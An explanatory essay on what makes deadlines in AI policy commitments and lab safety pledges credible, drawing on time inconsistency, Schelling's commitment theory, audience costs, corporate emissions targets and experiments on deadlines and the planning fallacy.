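# What makes deadlines credible in AI policy commitments and lab safety pledges

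## What a deadline is and the ways it can fail

A deadline is a date by which somebody has to start or finish a particular act. Governments and companies both use deadlines to manage the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Legislatures set the dates when new rules begin to bind AI developers, and developers announce when they will publish safety plans or finish security work. Some of these deadlines are met, while others are missed, changed or quietly dropped. People who plan around a deadline want to know in advance which outcome to expect.

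A *credible deadline* is a date that others have good reason to expect the promiser to keep, because missing or moving it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. Sincerity is not enough, because a company can intend in January to meet a deadline and find in late February that missing it has become the better option. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

A hypothetical example shows the parts of a deadline. In early January, a company announces that it will publish a safety document by 1 March.

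### The parts of a deadline

The first part is the promised act, which is vague here. Either a page of principles or two hundred pages of test results would count as "a safety document". Real promises have the same weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development. Such wording often leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a company has kept its commitment.

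A deadline's date can apply to the start of an act or to its end. Gersen and O'Connell (2008) note in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, a study of federal agencies, that American statutes contain both kinds. If the company had promised only to "begin work" by 1 March, a single meeting would have kept the promise. A round, memorable date also has some value as a focal point, a choice that people settle on without talking because each expects the others to find it obvious.

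It also matters who set the date, who can move it and who can see whether the company kept it. Gersen and O'Connell model a statutory deadline with three actors: a principal who wants something done, an agent who has to do it, and a monitor who checks. In American government these are roughly Congress, an agency and a court. In the invented case the company is both principal and agent, and it is also the monitor unless outsiders take an interest. It chose 1 March, can change the web page in an afternoon, and decides what to report. Outsiders can at least check easily whether it has published, but if it had promised to complete an internal security review, they couldn't tell whether it had done so.

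But a date that a body sets for itself need not be weak. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* (Mastrodimos, 2023) examines why American agencies, which already struggle with deadlines from Congress, presidents and courts, write more into their own regulations. Outsiders can sue over these deadlines, and most courts that have considered the question have held the agency to its date. Mastrodimos offers two reasons why an agency would still set one. The deadline can entrench a policy so that it outlasts a change of administration, and it can convince regulated firms that the agency means to enforce its rules, so that they comply without resisting. An agency's own deadline can bind it more tightly than one in a president's executive order, which generally gives outsiders no right to sue. The self-imposed deadline is a *commitment device*, a step taken now that makes it difficult or impossible to change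 course later. The company could do something similar by writing 1 March into a contract with a customer.

The last element is the *default outcome*, which is what happens automatically if the date passes and the promise has not been kept. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu 2025) distinguishes several possibilities in American law. Some deadlines take away a court's power to hear a case. Spending deadlines end an agency's authority to use the money. With others, the duty continues. In *Dolan v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court described deadlines that are meant to produce speed but leave an official's power to act intact after the date. Wu points out that this makes sense for a reluctant agency, because losing permission to do a task is little punishment for an agency that never wanted to do it.

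The same reasoning applies to the company if it would rather not publish. If nothing happens when it misses the 2 March deadline, it has reason to delay. If it may not release its next product until the document is out, it loses sales with every day of delay, which gives the deadline some force. Going back on a promise can also lose the company public support, known as an audience cost, if people are watching whether it keeps the promise.

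### Calendar dates and event triggers

Instead of setting a date, the company could have promised to publish "before we release our next model". That is an *event trigger*, a condition that starts an obligation when something happens. It ties the timing of the obligation to the danger. If the next model arrives in February, a document published on 1 March is too late, and if the model slips to autumn, there may be no harm in waiting. But somebody has to decide whether the event has occurred, and the company might call its new system an "update" and argue that the condition has not been met.

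Central banks have long used both forms in public promises about future interest rates. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance* describes what happened when the bank mixed the two. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the bank promised not to raise its main rate until inflation was sustainably between 2 and 3 per cent, which was an event trigger. From February 2021 it added that it did not expect this condition to be met "until 2024 at the earliest". Journalists and traders focused on 2024. When the bank raised the rate in 2022, it drew heavy criticism for breaking a promise that, as the bank understood it, had always depended on the economy.

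According to the bank's review, academic research on balance favours conditions over dates, because conditions work better when something unexpected happens, but a date can be more powerful in extreme circumstances. A date is also much easier to understand. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI, because inflation figures are published on a schedule for everyone to read, whereas the dangerous abilities of an unreleased AI model are visible mainly to the people who built it. The warning about mixed messages does seem to apply. If a company says "when the tests are ready, probably by March", many people will take March as the deadline.

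A *long-stop date* is a cleaner way to join the two forms. It is a fixed date by which an obligation starts even if its event trigger has not occurred, as in "before our next release, and in any case by 31 December". The European Commission proposed this design for certain duties in the EU's AI law, which would have started some months after technical standards became available, with what the law firm CMS describes as backstop dates in 2027 and 2028. Committees of the European Parliament objected that the trigger created too much uncertainty, and the final deal kept only fixed dates, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026).

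### Six outcomes

A dated promise can be kept or broken, but other outcomes are also possible. Together, these outcomes fall into six classes.

| Outcome | The company and its promise for 1 March |
|---|---|
| Met on time | The full document appears on or before 1 March. |
| Met late | The company lets 1 March pass and publishes on 20 March. |
| Moved before it fell due | On 20 February the company announces a new date, 1 June. |
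| Met in form but not in substance | On 1 March the company publishes two pages of general principles, with no tests and no thresholds. |
| Withdrawn | The company drops the promise and sets no new date for the same act. |
| Still pending | The promise stands and the document has not appeared, either because 1 March lies ahead or because it has passed. |

The classification depends on the original date, so a company that moves its date to 1 June and publishes that day counts as having moved its deadline rather than having met it on time. A new date announced on 5 March doesn't count as a move, because the promise is already overdue by then.

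Whether a deadline was met in form but not in substance is a judgment, and the answer can depend on the standard used. Stelling and colleagues measured AI companies against practices from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The best company scored 34 per cent and the median was 18 per cent. By that standard, nearly every AI safety document ever published would count as lacking substance. A fairer, narrower test for a deadline is whether the document does what the company led people to expect when it made the promise.

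A promise listed as "still pending" may already be behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2026 that major weapons programmes took more than 12 years on average to deliver. The true average may be longer, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026), because officials had left some delivery dates unchanged despite known delays. Those programmes were not late on paper. A pending promise therefore needs a note of whether its date has passed and, where there is evidence, whether anybody still expects to keep it.

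### Why a count of missed dates misleads

Suppose a rival makes the same promise for 1 March but publishes on 8 March. The company announces on 20 February that its date is now 1 June, and publishes on 1 June. A tally of missed dates would show one miss for the rival and none for the company, even though the rival's readers waited seven days beyond the original date and the company's readers waited 92. The company could also have moved the date again in May.

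People who learn of a delay early can change their plans. That is a reason to class moved deadlines separately from late ones, but not to leave moved deadlines out of the count.

Large organisations often move dates this way. GAO's *Information Technology* (2008) examined "rebaselining", which means replacing a project's cost, schedule and performance goals with new ones. From a survey of 180 projects, GAO estimated that 48 per cent of the federal government's major computing projects had been rebaselined, about half of those at least twice. Many had legitimate reasons, such as a change in the project's purpose or funding, but GAO warned that agencies can also use a new baseline to mask delay. One Coast Guard system had slipped five years. In defence procurement, each new baseline had reset measured cost growth to zero, until Congress required the Pentagon to report against the original baseline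 as well as the current one. The same remedy, keeping the original date on the record, suits any deadline.

Withdrawal distorts the count even more. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) traced 1,041 companies that had set targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Of these, 633 achieved their targets, 88 failed, and 320, almost a third, never disclosed an outcome. Finnair, Finland's national airline, was one of the 320. *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) describes how Finnair didn't mention its 2020 target when the year came and replaced it with new targets for 2025 and 2045.

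Counting only admitted failures gives a failure rate of 8.5 per cent. Jiang and colleagues used emissions data to check the vanished targets that set an absolute level of emissions, and found that 63 per cent of those companies would have missed them. If the same share held for all 320 companies whose targets vanished, the true failure rate would be about 28 per cent. This is a rough extrapolation, because the other vanished targets may have had different outcomes, and some companies had replaced a 2020 target with a more ambitious one.

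The failures drew little attention. The news media covered only three of the 88, all of which the companies had admitted themselves. Jiang and colleagues detected no significant penalty from investors or environmental rating agencies, although the original announcements had brought better ratings and more favorable coverage. More pressure did not clearly help either. Targets disappeared more often in countries with carbon pricing and mandatory environmental reporting, perhaps because a company under scrutiny would rather let a target disappear than report missing it. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that companies in the other countries may have reported their successes less reliably.

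As with these emissions targets, a company that makes an AI pledge sets the goal and reports on its own progress. But a few dozen watchers can follow a dozen leading AI developers much more closely than anyone followed a thousand emitters, so someone is probably more likely to notice if an AI pledge disappears.

### Three kinds of AI commitment

A *frontier safety framework* is a document in which an AI developer says how it will test its strongest models for severe risks and what it will do about those risks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with one in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A company can usually rewrite its own framework, and Anthropic's had reached version 3.4 in METR's list, *Published company policies*. But a California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Frameworks have become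 more detailed, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that they still sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

A law has a *phase-in* when its parts begin to apply on different dates. The European Union's AI Act is the largest example. It entered into force in August 2024, and its first prohibitions applied six months later. The main rules for high-risk systems were due on 2 August 2026, but according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, legislators postponed them, by sixteen months or more in most cases.

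A *conditional pause* is a promise or proposed rule to stop developing or releasing AI models if a stated condition is met. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett) proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would halt certain work, and other developers would then halt related work. Such a promise is triggered by an event and often has no date, so outsiders cannot call it late until someone has the authority to declare that the condition has been met. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's list of what a credible pause has to specify: "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates."

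## Theory: when a date can bind the one who set it

A company that promises a safety document by 1 March benefits from the promise in January, because the promise reassures customers and may persuade legislators to leave the company alone. By late February the company has already had that benefit, and all that remains is the work of producing the document.

The standard analysis of this problem, known as time inconsistency, is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They considered a government that wants only what is best for its citizens and never changes its goals. They call its policy consistent if, in every period, it picks the best action available, given what people have already done and that it will keep choosing this way. A government that always does this generally gets worse results than one that can hold itself to a plan.

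One of their examples concerns a flood plain where society would be best off if nobody built houses. The government announces that it won't pay for dams and levees there. If people believe it, they live elsewhere and the government spends nothing. But once houses stand in the flood plain, protecting them becomes the better choice. People foresee this, so they build houses there, and the army's engineers then build the levees. A law against building houses there would prevent this.

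The algebra for two periods shows where the loss comes from. Let x₁ and x₂ stand for what people do in each period, π₂ for the government's policy in period 2, and S for social welfare. A government that chooses π₂ only when period 2 arrives sets

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0

so that the direct effect of the policy balances its effect on what people do in the same period. A government that could fix π₂ in advance would add another term to the left-hand side:

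(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

This term is the value of what people do in period 1 because of the policy they expect in period 2. In the flood plain example, it covers the houses that people decide not to build. By period 2 people have already made those decisions, so a government that chooses its policy then leaves the term out.

An AI law with a deadline can follow the same pattern. A legislature sets the deadline so that companies will prepare for it. If few have prepared when it arrives, enforcing the law would disrupt many businesses, and postponing the deadline looks better. Companies that expect a postponement have less reason to prepare, which makes the postponement more likely.

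Governments sometimes solve the problem. Once a useful invention exists, society would gain from letting everyone copy it immediately, but few people seriously propose this because it would discourage the next inventor. Kydland and Prescott point out that the debate is instead about how long a patent should last. A patent is a promise with an end date, and governments set that date by a general rule instead of deciding again after each invention. Central banks are another example. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), traced the central bank reforms of the 1990s to this research and judged that the reforms had arguably helped keep inflation low.

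In the Academy's two-period version of the argument, nothing unexpected happens, so the government learns nothing that would justify changing course. Real deadlines often move because somebody has learned something, and a legislature that discovers a technical standard isn't ready may be right to wait. But outsiders often can't tell a justified delay from a convenient one, because a promiser who prefers to delay can usually find some news to blame.

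### The condition for keeping a date

When the date arrives, a promiser who cares only about costs and benefits will keep it if

G < p × L + D

Here G is what the promiser gains from delay, p is the chance that people who can impose a penalty notice the delay, L is the penalty if they do, and D is what the promiser loses from the default outcome.

Suppose the company would gain 10 by delaying, in whatever unit it uses to compare money, staff time and trouble. Missing the date has a one-half chance of causing embarrassment, which the company counts as a loss of 4. The expected loss is 2, so the company gains 8 on average by missing the date. Delay would still be the better choice with more publicity, because even certain embarrassment would be a loss of only 4.

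Suppose missing the date also triggers a default outcome that costs the company 12, such as a ban on releasing its next product until the document is out. Missing the date then costs 14 on average and saves only 10, so the company publishes on time.

A promiser can also change these numbers deliberately. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) gives the example of a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so the buyer can't convince him just by refusing to go higher. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000 the house would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

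Schelling, an economist, recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he saw such tactics constantly during five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations. He argues that a commitment works only if it is hard to reverse and the other side knows about it. A buyer who made his bet in secret would give up his freedom and gain nothing.

The seller can get around even an open bet by offering the third person a small sum to cancel it and threatening otherwise to sell for $16,000. The third person would win nothing if that sale went through, and so is better off accepting. Schelling's remedy is to bet with so many people that finding and paying them all costs too much. Similarly, a company that writes its date into contracts with fifty customers is harder to release from that date than a company with one such contract.

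### When the enforcer would rather extend

The default outcome in the worked example binds the company only if somebody lets it happen. Suppose a regulator controls the ban on new products and can also grant an extension. The regulator would lose 8 by imposing the ban, through angry customers, lawsuits and calls from ministers. It would lose only 1 by granting an extension, from a day of bad press. Once the company has missed the date, the regulator is therefore better off by 7 if it extends. The company can work this out in advance, so it expects to lose 2 through embarrassment and nothing from the ban, while delay still saves it 10.

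| Situation | Gain from delay | Expected cost of delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embarrassment only | 10 | 2 | The date slips |
| Embarrassment and a certain ban | 10 | 2 + 12 = 14 | The company keeps the date |
| Embarrassment and a ban that the regulator will waive | 10 | 2 + 0 = 2 | The regulator moves the date |

A harsh default is therefore not credible if the people who control the date also dislike the default. The regulator has its own time inconsistency. Before the date, it wants the company to believe in the ban, but if the company misses the date, the threat has failed and imposing the ban brings only losses. Schelling observed that both sides then want to undo the commitment, although they may disagree about how, and the side that made the threat still has to protect its reputation.

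Companies can rarely be certain of an extension. If q is the chance of getting one, a company that delays loses 12 × (1 − q) on average from the ban, plus 2 from embarrassment whether or not it gets the extension. This total exceeds the 10 it would lose by meeting the deadline only if q is below one third. So even a company that thinks the regulator will probably stand firm may do better to delay.

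A harsher ban can make the deadline more or less credible. If the ban cost the company 24 and the chance of an extension stayed the same, the company would keep the date for any q below two thirds. But a harsher ban usually also does more damage to customers and the economy, which makes the regulator more reluctant to impose it. Schelling argues that a threat is too large only when its size makes people doubt it, and he compares such threats to prison for overtime parking.

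A better default hurts the promiser while doing little harm to the enforcer. If collecting a fine left the regulator only half a unit worse off, it would prefer the fine to an extension. The penalty can also start small and grow. Schelling notes that a landlord who wants tenants out will find it easier to shut off the utilities than to threaten a forcible eviction. A modest daily fine has a similar advantage, because no single day's fine is drastic enough to make the regulator reluctant to impose it.

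Another approach is to take the decision away from the enforcer. Schelling describes American officials negotiating under a law that Congress won't be back in time to change, so their foreign counterparts can see that pressing them for concessions is useless. Hammer provisions work on the same principle. These are clauses in a statute that automatically put a strict rule into force if an agency misses its deadline. But the legislature can repeal such a clause, so the clause only makes an extension harder. And a rule that nobody can waive will take effect even when there is a good reason for the delay.

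A penalty's terms have to be clear enough for others to see whether the enforcer has applied it. In 1950 the American agency that ran Marshall Plan aid announced that it would give more to countries with sound economic policies and less to the others. But it had not settled how much each country would otherwise receive. As Schelling points out, this meant nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, so the plan was hard to believe.

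### Audience costs

If a company sets its own deadline and nothing happens automatically when it passes, the company's only reasons to meet it are the chance of being caught and the penalty. Political scientists have studied a similar problem in international crises, where no court can make a leader carry out a threat of force. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, a penalty imposed by the domestic audience, which grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. A leader with a stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, so that leader's threats are more believable. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian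 states.

By the same logic, a company that repeats its deadline in speeches, parliamentary hearings and letters to investors has more to lose by missing it than a company that mentioned it once.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including the Suez and Cuban missile crises, and found hardly any. Leaders seldom made threats clear enough to bind them, because they wanted flexibility. When they backed down, they could argue that the other side's action was not the kind they had warned about, or that a small step already taken had fulfilled the threat. Voters also cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched an earlier statement. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for not carrying out a threat to use it.

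Audience costs may be larger than the historical record suggests, because leaders who fear them will avoid bluffing, leaving few punished bluffs to find. Trager (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, estimated how much public approval an American president loses by backing down after a threat, compared with the other options in a crisis. In some circumstances the loss can be so large that a president would prefer to fight a war without winning it. This is compatible with what Snyder and Borghard found, because audiences might severely punish backing down from an unambiguous threat while leaders take care not to make one. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, found that the size of audience costs depends partly on press freedom and the rules for removing leaders.

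A deadline is in one respect better suited to audience costs than a military threat, because everyone knows when 1 March has passed, while "grave consequences" can mean almost anything. But the company can still be vague about what it has promised to do by then, and can still offer excuses.

The finding about voters and policy is a more serious problem. The people most likely to object to a missing safety document are those who wanted one anyway, and they would criticise the company even if it had never promised one. The audience cost of the date is only the extra anger caused by breaking the promise. Customers who never cared about the document may not add to it.

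The penalty also depends on somebody noticing. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies in their sample that missed their 2020 emissions targets, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. Twelve companies in the whole sample issued press releases about the outcome, and all twelve had met their targets. The press covered three of the 88 failures. If a company took that rate as its chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be more than 29 times the gain from delay to keep it to its target.

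Companies may suffer when a missed target does get publicity. After headlines reported that Kraft Heinz and FedEx had missed theirs, the companies' shares returned about 6 and 4 per cent less, respectively, over the following days than overall market movements would have predicted. Both companies also received shareholder proposals on the environment the next year. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and the larger study found no significant market reaction. Across the full sample, though, companies whose emissions got more media attention, and those in countries with a freer press, let fewer targets disappear. Scrutiny may explain this, but such companies and countries also differ in many other ways.

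### Dates that recur

A company that gains 10 from delay won't keep a deadline if missing it brings only embarrassment worth 4, but the loss can be much larger if the company expects to make more promises. Schelling argued that many agreements hold only because each side wants further agreements and knows that cheating would rule them out. He imagined two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each might cheat once the other has paid. If they take turns giving small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment at a time, and each has a reason to keep going.

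Suppose the company has a new date to meet every quarter, and being trusted is worth 3 to it in each later quarter. After each date there is an 80 per cent chance that the series continues, and a single miss destroys the trust permanently. The expected value of staying trusted is 3 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …), or 12. This exceeds the 10 it would gain from delay, so the company meets the date. If the chance of continuing falls to 70 per cent, the value drops to 7 and the company delays. A promiser that expects to be gone soon, such as a government about to lose an election, has little of this incentive, and no promiser has any at the last date in a series.

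Schelling compares splitting a promise into steps to repaying a loan in regular instalments and holding frequent examinations in a college course. If a company promises to finish a security programme in five years and sets no earlier dates, outsiders learn little about its reliability until the end. Yearly milestones give them evidence sooner, and each one puts the company's reputation at risk again.

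An enforcer can have a reputation to protect as well. In the worked example, the regulator lost only 1 by granting an extension. But if ten other companies were watching and each then missed its own date, the regulator would lose another 1 for each, or 11 in total. That is more than the 8 it would lose by imposing the ban, so it would enforce the deadline. A regulator that does grant an extension therefore has a strong reason to describe the case as exceptional, and companies have a reason to doubt that description.

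### Why promises gather on certain dates

Penalties can explain why somebody meets a deadline, but not why so many deadlines fall on 31 December or at a summit. Schelling asked an informal sample of people where they would go to meet somebody in New York City with no prior arrangement and no way to communicate. A majority chose Grand Central Station. He also asked them to pick the exact minute, and almost all of them chose noon, though any of the day's 1,440 minutes would have worked if both people had picked it.

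The station was probably a natural choice for this group because Schelling questioned them in New Haven, Connecticut, and a traveller from there might well arrive by train. He acknowledged that his sample was unscientific, and experimenters have since tested focal points under controlled conditions.

Schelling thought a focal point has to be both prominent and unique. He gave people a map with one house and many crossroads and asked them to choose a meeting place. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

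The end of the year, an anniversary and the next summit on a given subject stand out as focal points because there is usually only one of each to choose from. This made the next summit a natural deadline for the AI companies that made safety pledges in Seoul in 2024, and they chose it. A summit also brings ministers and reporters together, so a missed promise is more likely to attract attention. New Year's Eve is just as conspicuous but lacks this advantage, because few people are checking on companies then.

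The most obvious date may not suit the work. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two parachutists who can't communicate head for a landmark on the map, even when they have landed close to each other and far from the landmark. A summit date can likewise be too early for careful testing or much later than necessary.

A shared date can help rivals who would all like to act but don't want to go first. Suppose two AI companies are considering publishing their safety tests. If both publish, each gains 5, because customers can compare them and neither looks unusually risky. A company that publishes alone loses 3, because reporters examine its problems and ignore its rival's. A company that holds back gains and loses nothing. Each will publish only if it puts the chance of the other publishing above three eighths. Without a date, both may wait indefinitely. If both know that everyone sees the summit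 as the date for publishing, each can expect the other to publish then and so has reason to publish too. Schelling suggested that spontaneous revolts may work this way. Because people are safer acting in large numbers, they need a signal so clear that everyone can count on everyone else to act on it.

### Why one extension leads to another

The same reasoning explains why it is hard to set a credible new date once a deadline has moved. According to Schelling, a negotiator who drops a demand from 60 per cent to 50 can stop there, because both sides see an equal split as a natural place to stop. If he drops to 49, the other side will assume that he will keep conceding. A deadline that moves from 31 December to 11 February has a similar problem, because nothing about 11 February makes people expect it to hold. A new date set at the next summit, or exactly a year later, has a better chance of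 holding.

People also learn about the enforcer when it grants an extension. Suppose companies believe there is a 20 per cent chance that their regulator is lenient. A lenient regulator grants an extension 80 per cent of the time, and a strict one does so 20 per cent of the time, in real emergencies. The overall chance of an extension is then 32 per cent, just below the one-third threshold in the worked example, so a company with the costs in that example keeps its date.

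Then the regulator grants an extension. Companies now have reason to think it is as likely to be lenient as strict, and the chance of another extension rises to 50 per cent. The expected cost of delay therefore falls from just over 10 to 8, so the same company will miss the next date. The regulator may have been strict all along and granted the extension because of a real emergency, but companies can't see that, so they react to the extension itself.

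### When a shared date is not enough

A focal date settles when people will act, but it gives no reason to act to someone who gains by not acting. In Schelling's example, two strangers in New York could both choose noon at Grand Central because they both wanted to meet. If one had owed the other money and wanted to avoid him, he could have used the same focal point to stay away.

The two AI companies can be in the same position. Suppose a company that holds back while its rival publishes gains 7, because it can study the rival's tests and put its own staff to work on the next product. Publishing alongside the rival still brings only 5, and publishing alone still loses 3. Whatever its rival does, each company now does better by holding back. So neither will publish, even if both agree that the summit is the obvious date.

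Even a modest penalty for missing the date can change this. With a penalty of 2.5, a company that holds back while its rival publishes ends up with 4.5, less than the 5 it would get by publishing too. But if it expects the rival to hold back, it still does better by holding back and taking the penalty than by publishing alone. Each company therefore wants to publish if the other does, so a shared date can again bring them to act together, provided each trusts the other to meet it. If each expects the other to ignore the date, the penalty must be above 3, which makes publishing the better choice whatever the other does.

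## Experiments on deadlines and coordination

The arguments so far depend on people knowing roughly how long a job will take, responding sensibly to penalties and being able to tell which date others will find obvious. Psychologists and economists have tested these assumptions, mostly on university students and for small sums of money. People do worse than assumed, and the best-known result in the field rested on false data.

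### Deadlines that people set for themselves

For more than twenty years, the standard evidence on self-imposed deadlines was a 2002 paper by Ariely and Wertenbroch in the journal *Psychological Science*. In one study, 99 professionals on an executive course at MIT each wrote three short papers. One class had evenly spaced deadlines, and students in the other chose their own. In another study, 60 people had three weeks to proofread three texts containing 100 errors each. Twenty had a deadline every week, twenty chose their own dates, and twenty could hand in everything on the last day. According to the paper, people with weekly deadlines found 136 errors on average, while those with only a final deadline found 71. Many participants set themselves binding deadlines, but these reportedly worked less well than the ones the experimenters imposed.

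The journal retracted the paper on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted after sleuths find signs of data tampering*. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026) had reported in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* that, in the proofreading data, 18 of the 20 people with only a final deadline had found exactly as many errors in each of the three texts as another participant. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, they showed that 13 final grades in the executive course departed from the formula that produced all the others, and that 12 of these departures favoured the paper's argument. They concluded that someone had tampered with the data in both studies. Wertenbroch, who never had access to the data, found the evidence convincing and asked for the retraction. Ariely (2026), in *An Update*, wrote that neither his records nor his memory were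 sufficient to answer the questions.

Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, repeated the proofreading study with 124 people. They paid 20 cents for each error found and deducted $2 for each day a text was late, twice the original rates. The type of deadline made no detectable difference to the number of errors found, the days of delay or the money earned. In the original data everybody submitted every text, but in the replication the highest submission rate was 52 per cent, in the group with weekly deadlines. In an almost identical run with 120 people the year before, that group had submitted the fewest texts, so the ranking is probably noise. With about 40 people in each group, the replication could easily have missed a small benefit, though not one as large as the 2002 paper reported. FORRT's entry for *Procrastination, Deadlines, and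 Performance*, in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the study.

In two experiments with stricter deadlines, the deadlines did harm. Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, asked students in New York to put lists of 150 or 200 jumbled words into alphabetical order. In the main version, 197 students had two weeks to complete three lists for $15 each, and a list finished after its deadline earned nothing. Students with no deadline before the final day completed 47 per cent of the lists, those with evenly spaced deadlines completed 41 per cent, and those who could set their own completed 37 per cent. Only the difference between 47 and 37 per cent was statistically significant. In a shorter version with a single list, students who could set a deadline did somewhat better than those who couldn't, but the difference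 could have been due to chance.

The deadlines did change when students worked. Completions jumped just before each imposed deadline, and at the deadlines for the first two lists, the students who had them were level with or ahead of those who didn't. But the students without deadlines kept working and overtook them. Many students facing a deadline had started late, made mistakes and run out of time to correct them. Students who gave up on one list rarely attempted the next.

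In *Field and online experiments on self-control*, Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011) offered participants $95 to spend 75 hours studying in a particular place over five weeks. According to Hyndman and Bisin, over 60 per cent of those with no interim targets completed the hours, compared with about 40 per cent of those who also had to log about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks.

These results complicate Schelling's case for splitting a promise into steps. Outsiders may still learn early from interim dates whether a company is reliable, but if missing one date ends the whole arrangement, fewer people may finish. Refusing late work makes sense when late work is worthless, but a safety document is usually still useful three weeks late. A continuing duty with a growing fine therefore seems a better default than a deadline after which the company can abandon the task.

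Many people do want deadlines, though. In Bisin and Hyndman's experiment, 31 per cent of students with one list set themselves a deadline earlier than they had to. With three lists, between 33 and 62 per cent did so for the first list, depending on the session. In the proofreading replication, about nine in ten did. But setting a deadline was a poor sign that someone would finish. Students who set one rated themselves as less conscientious, and in the three-list version they completed 33 per cent of the work, compared with 40 per cent for those who could have set one but didn't. They may have set deadlines because they expected to struggle. A company has other motives for announcing a date, such as impressing customers, so outsiders have even less reason to treat the announcement as evidence that it will deliver.

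### Why sincere dates are often too early

A promiser can also miss a date because it was unrealistic, without being tempted to delay. The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to believe that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 Canadian students who were close to finishing an honours thesis when they would submit it. The 33 who submitted before the researchers stopped keeping records had predicted an average of 34 days and took an average of 55. Fewer than half of all 37 students met even the date they had predicted for the case in which everything went as badly as it could.

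A second study compared forecasts with deadlines. The researchers asked about a hundred students to name a task they expected to finish within a week, and 62 of them named academic work that had an external deadline. On average that work was due in 12.9 days. The students predicted that they would finish in 5.9 days and reported finishing in 11.0. About 81 per cent met the deadline, but only 39 per cent met their own forecast. Finishing times correlated strongly with the deadlines (0.82), while forecasts correlated with them only weakly (0.23).

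The students may have had easier work when the deadline was closer, so this comparison can't show that the deadlines caused them to finish when they did. Buehler and colleagues avoided that problem in a later study by giving 123 students the same computer assignment, which took about an hour, and randomly assigning a deadline of one week or two. Students with one week finished after 4.3 days on average and those with two weeks after 9.1, so the longer deadline delayed the work by almost five days.

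So it matters whether an announced date is a forecast or a deadline. "We expect to publish in March" is a forecast, and the students' record suggests it will slip if missing it has no consequences. A date is more likely to be met if the promiser loses something by missing it, even if the work starts late.

People can make their forecasts less optimistic, but it takes effort. In the same study, students who only recalled when they had finished similar assignments were still too optimistic. Another group also had to describe how they might finish the new assignment at their usual time, about a day before it was due. In that group, 60 per cent finished by their predicted date, compared with 29 per cent of students who received no such prompts. Their forecasts were still off by about as many days, but were now as likely to be too late as too early. This is an improvement for someone who has promised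 a date in public, because finishing early doesn't break the promise.

Companies may be more optimistic than individuals. The British magazine *The Psychologist* described a 2005 study in which people who estimated completion times in a group thought more about their own and their teammates' abilities, and made more optimistic estimates. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* reviews earlier experiments in which paying people for accurate predictions reduced optimistic bias and paying them to finish quickly made it worse. AI companies compete on speed, so their engineers' sincere estimates may be among the less reliable. But outsiders can be too pessimistic. In the last of Buehler and colleagues' studies, observers relied more on a person's past record and overestimated how long that person would take.

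### Agreements at the last moment

Many AI deadlines can be met only if several parties agree, as when legislators have to settle the text of a law. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988), in *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining*, studied when bargainers reach agreement by having pairs negotiate by computer over how to divide the chances of winning a prize. Pairs that didn't agree within the time limit got nothing. A large share of the agreements came in the final seconds. Changes to the prizes and to what each side knew affected the terms of the deals much more than their timing.

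The same thing happens outside the laboratory. In one sample of court cases studied by Williams (1983), 70 per cent settled within the last 30 days before trial, and 13 per cent on the day of the trial. Drug regulators' approvals also bunch shortly before their review dates.

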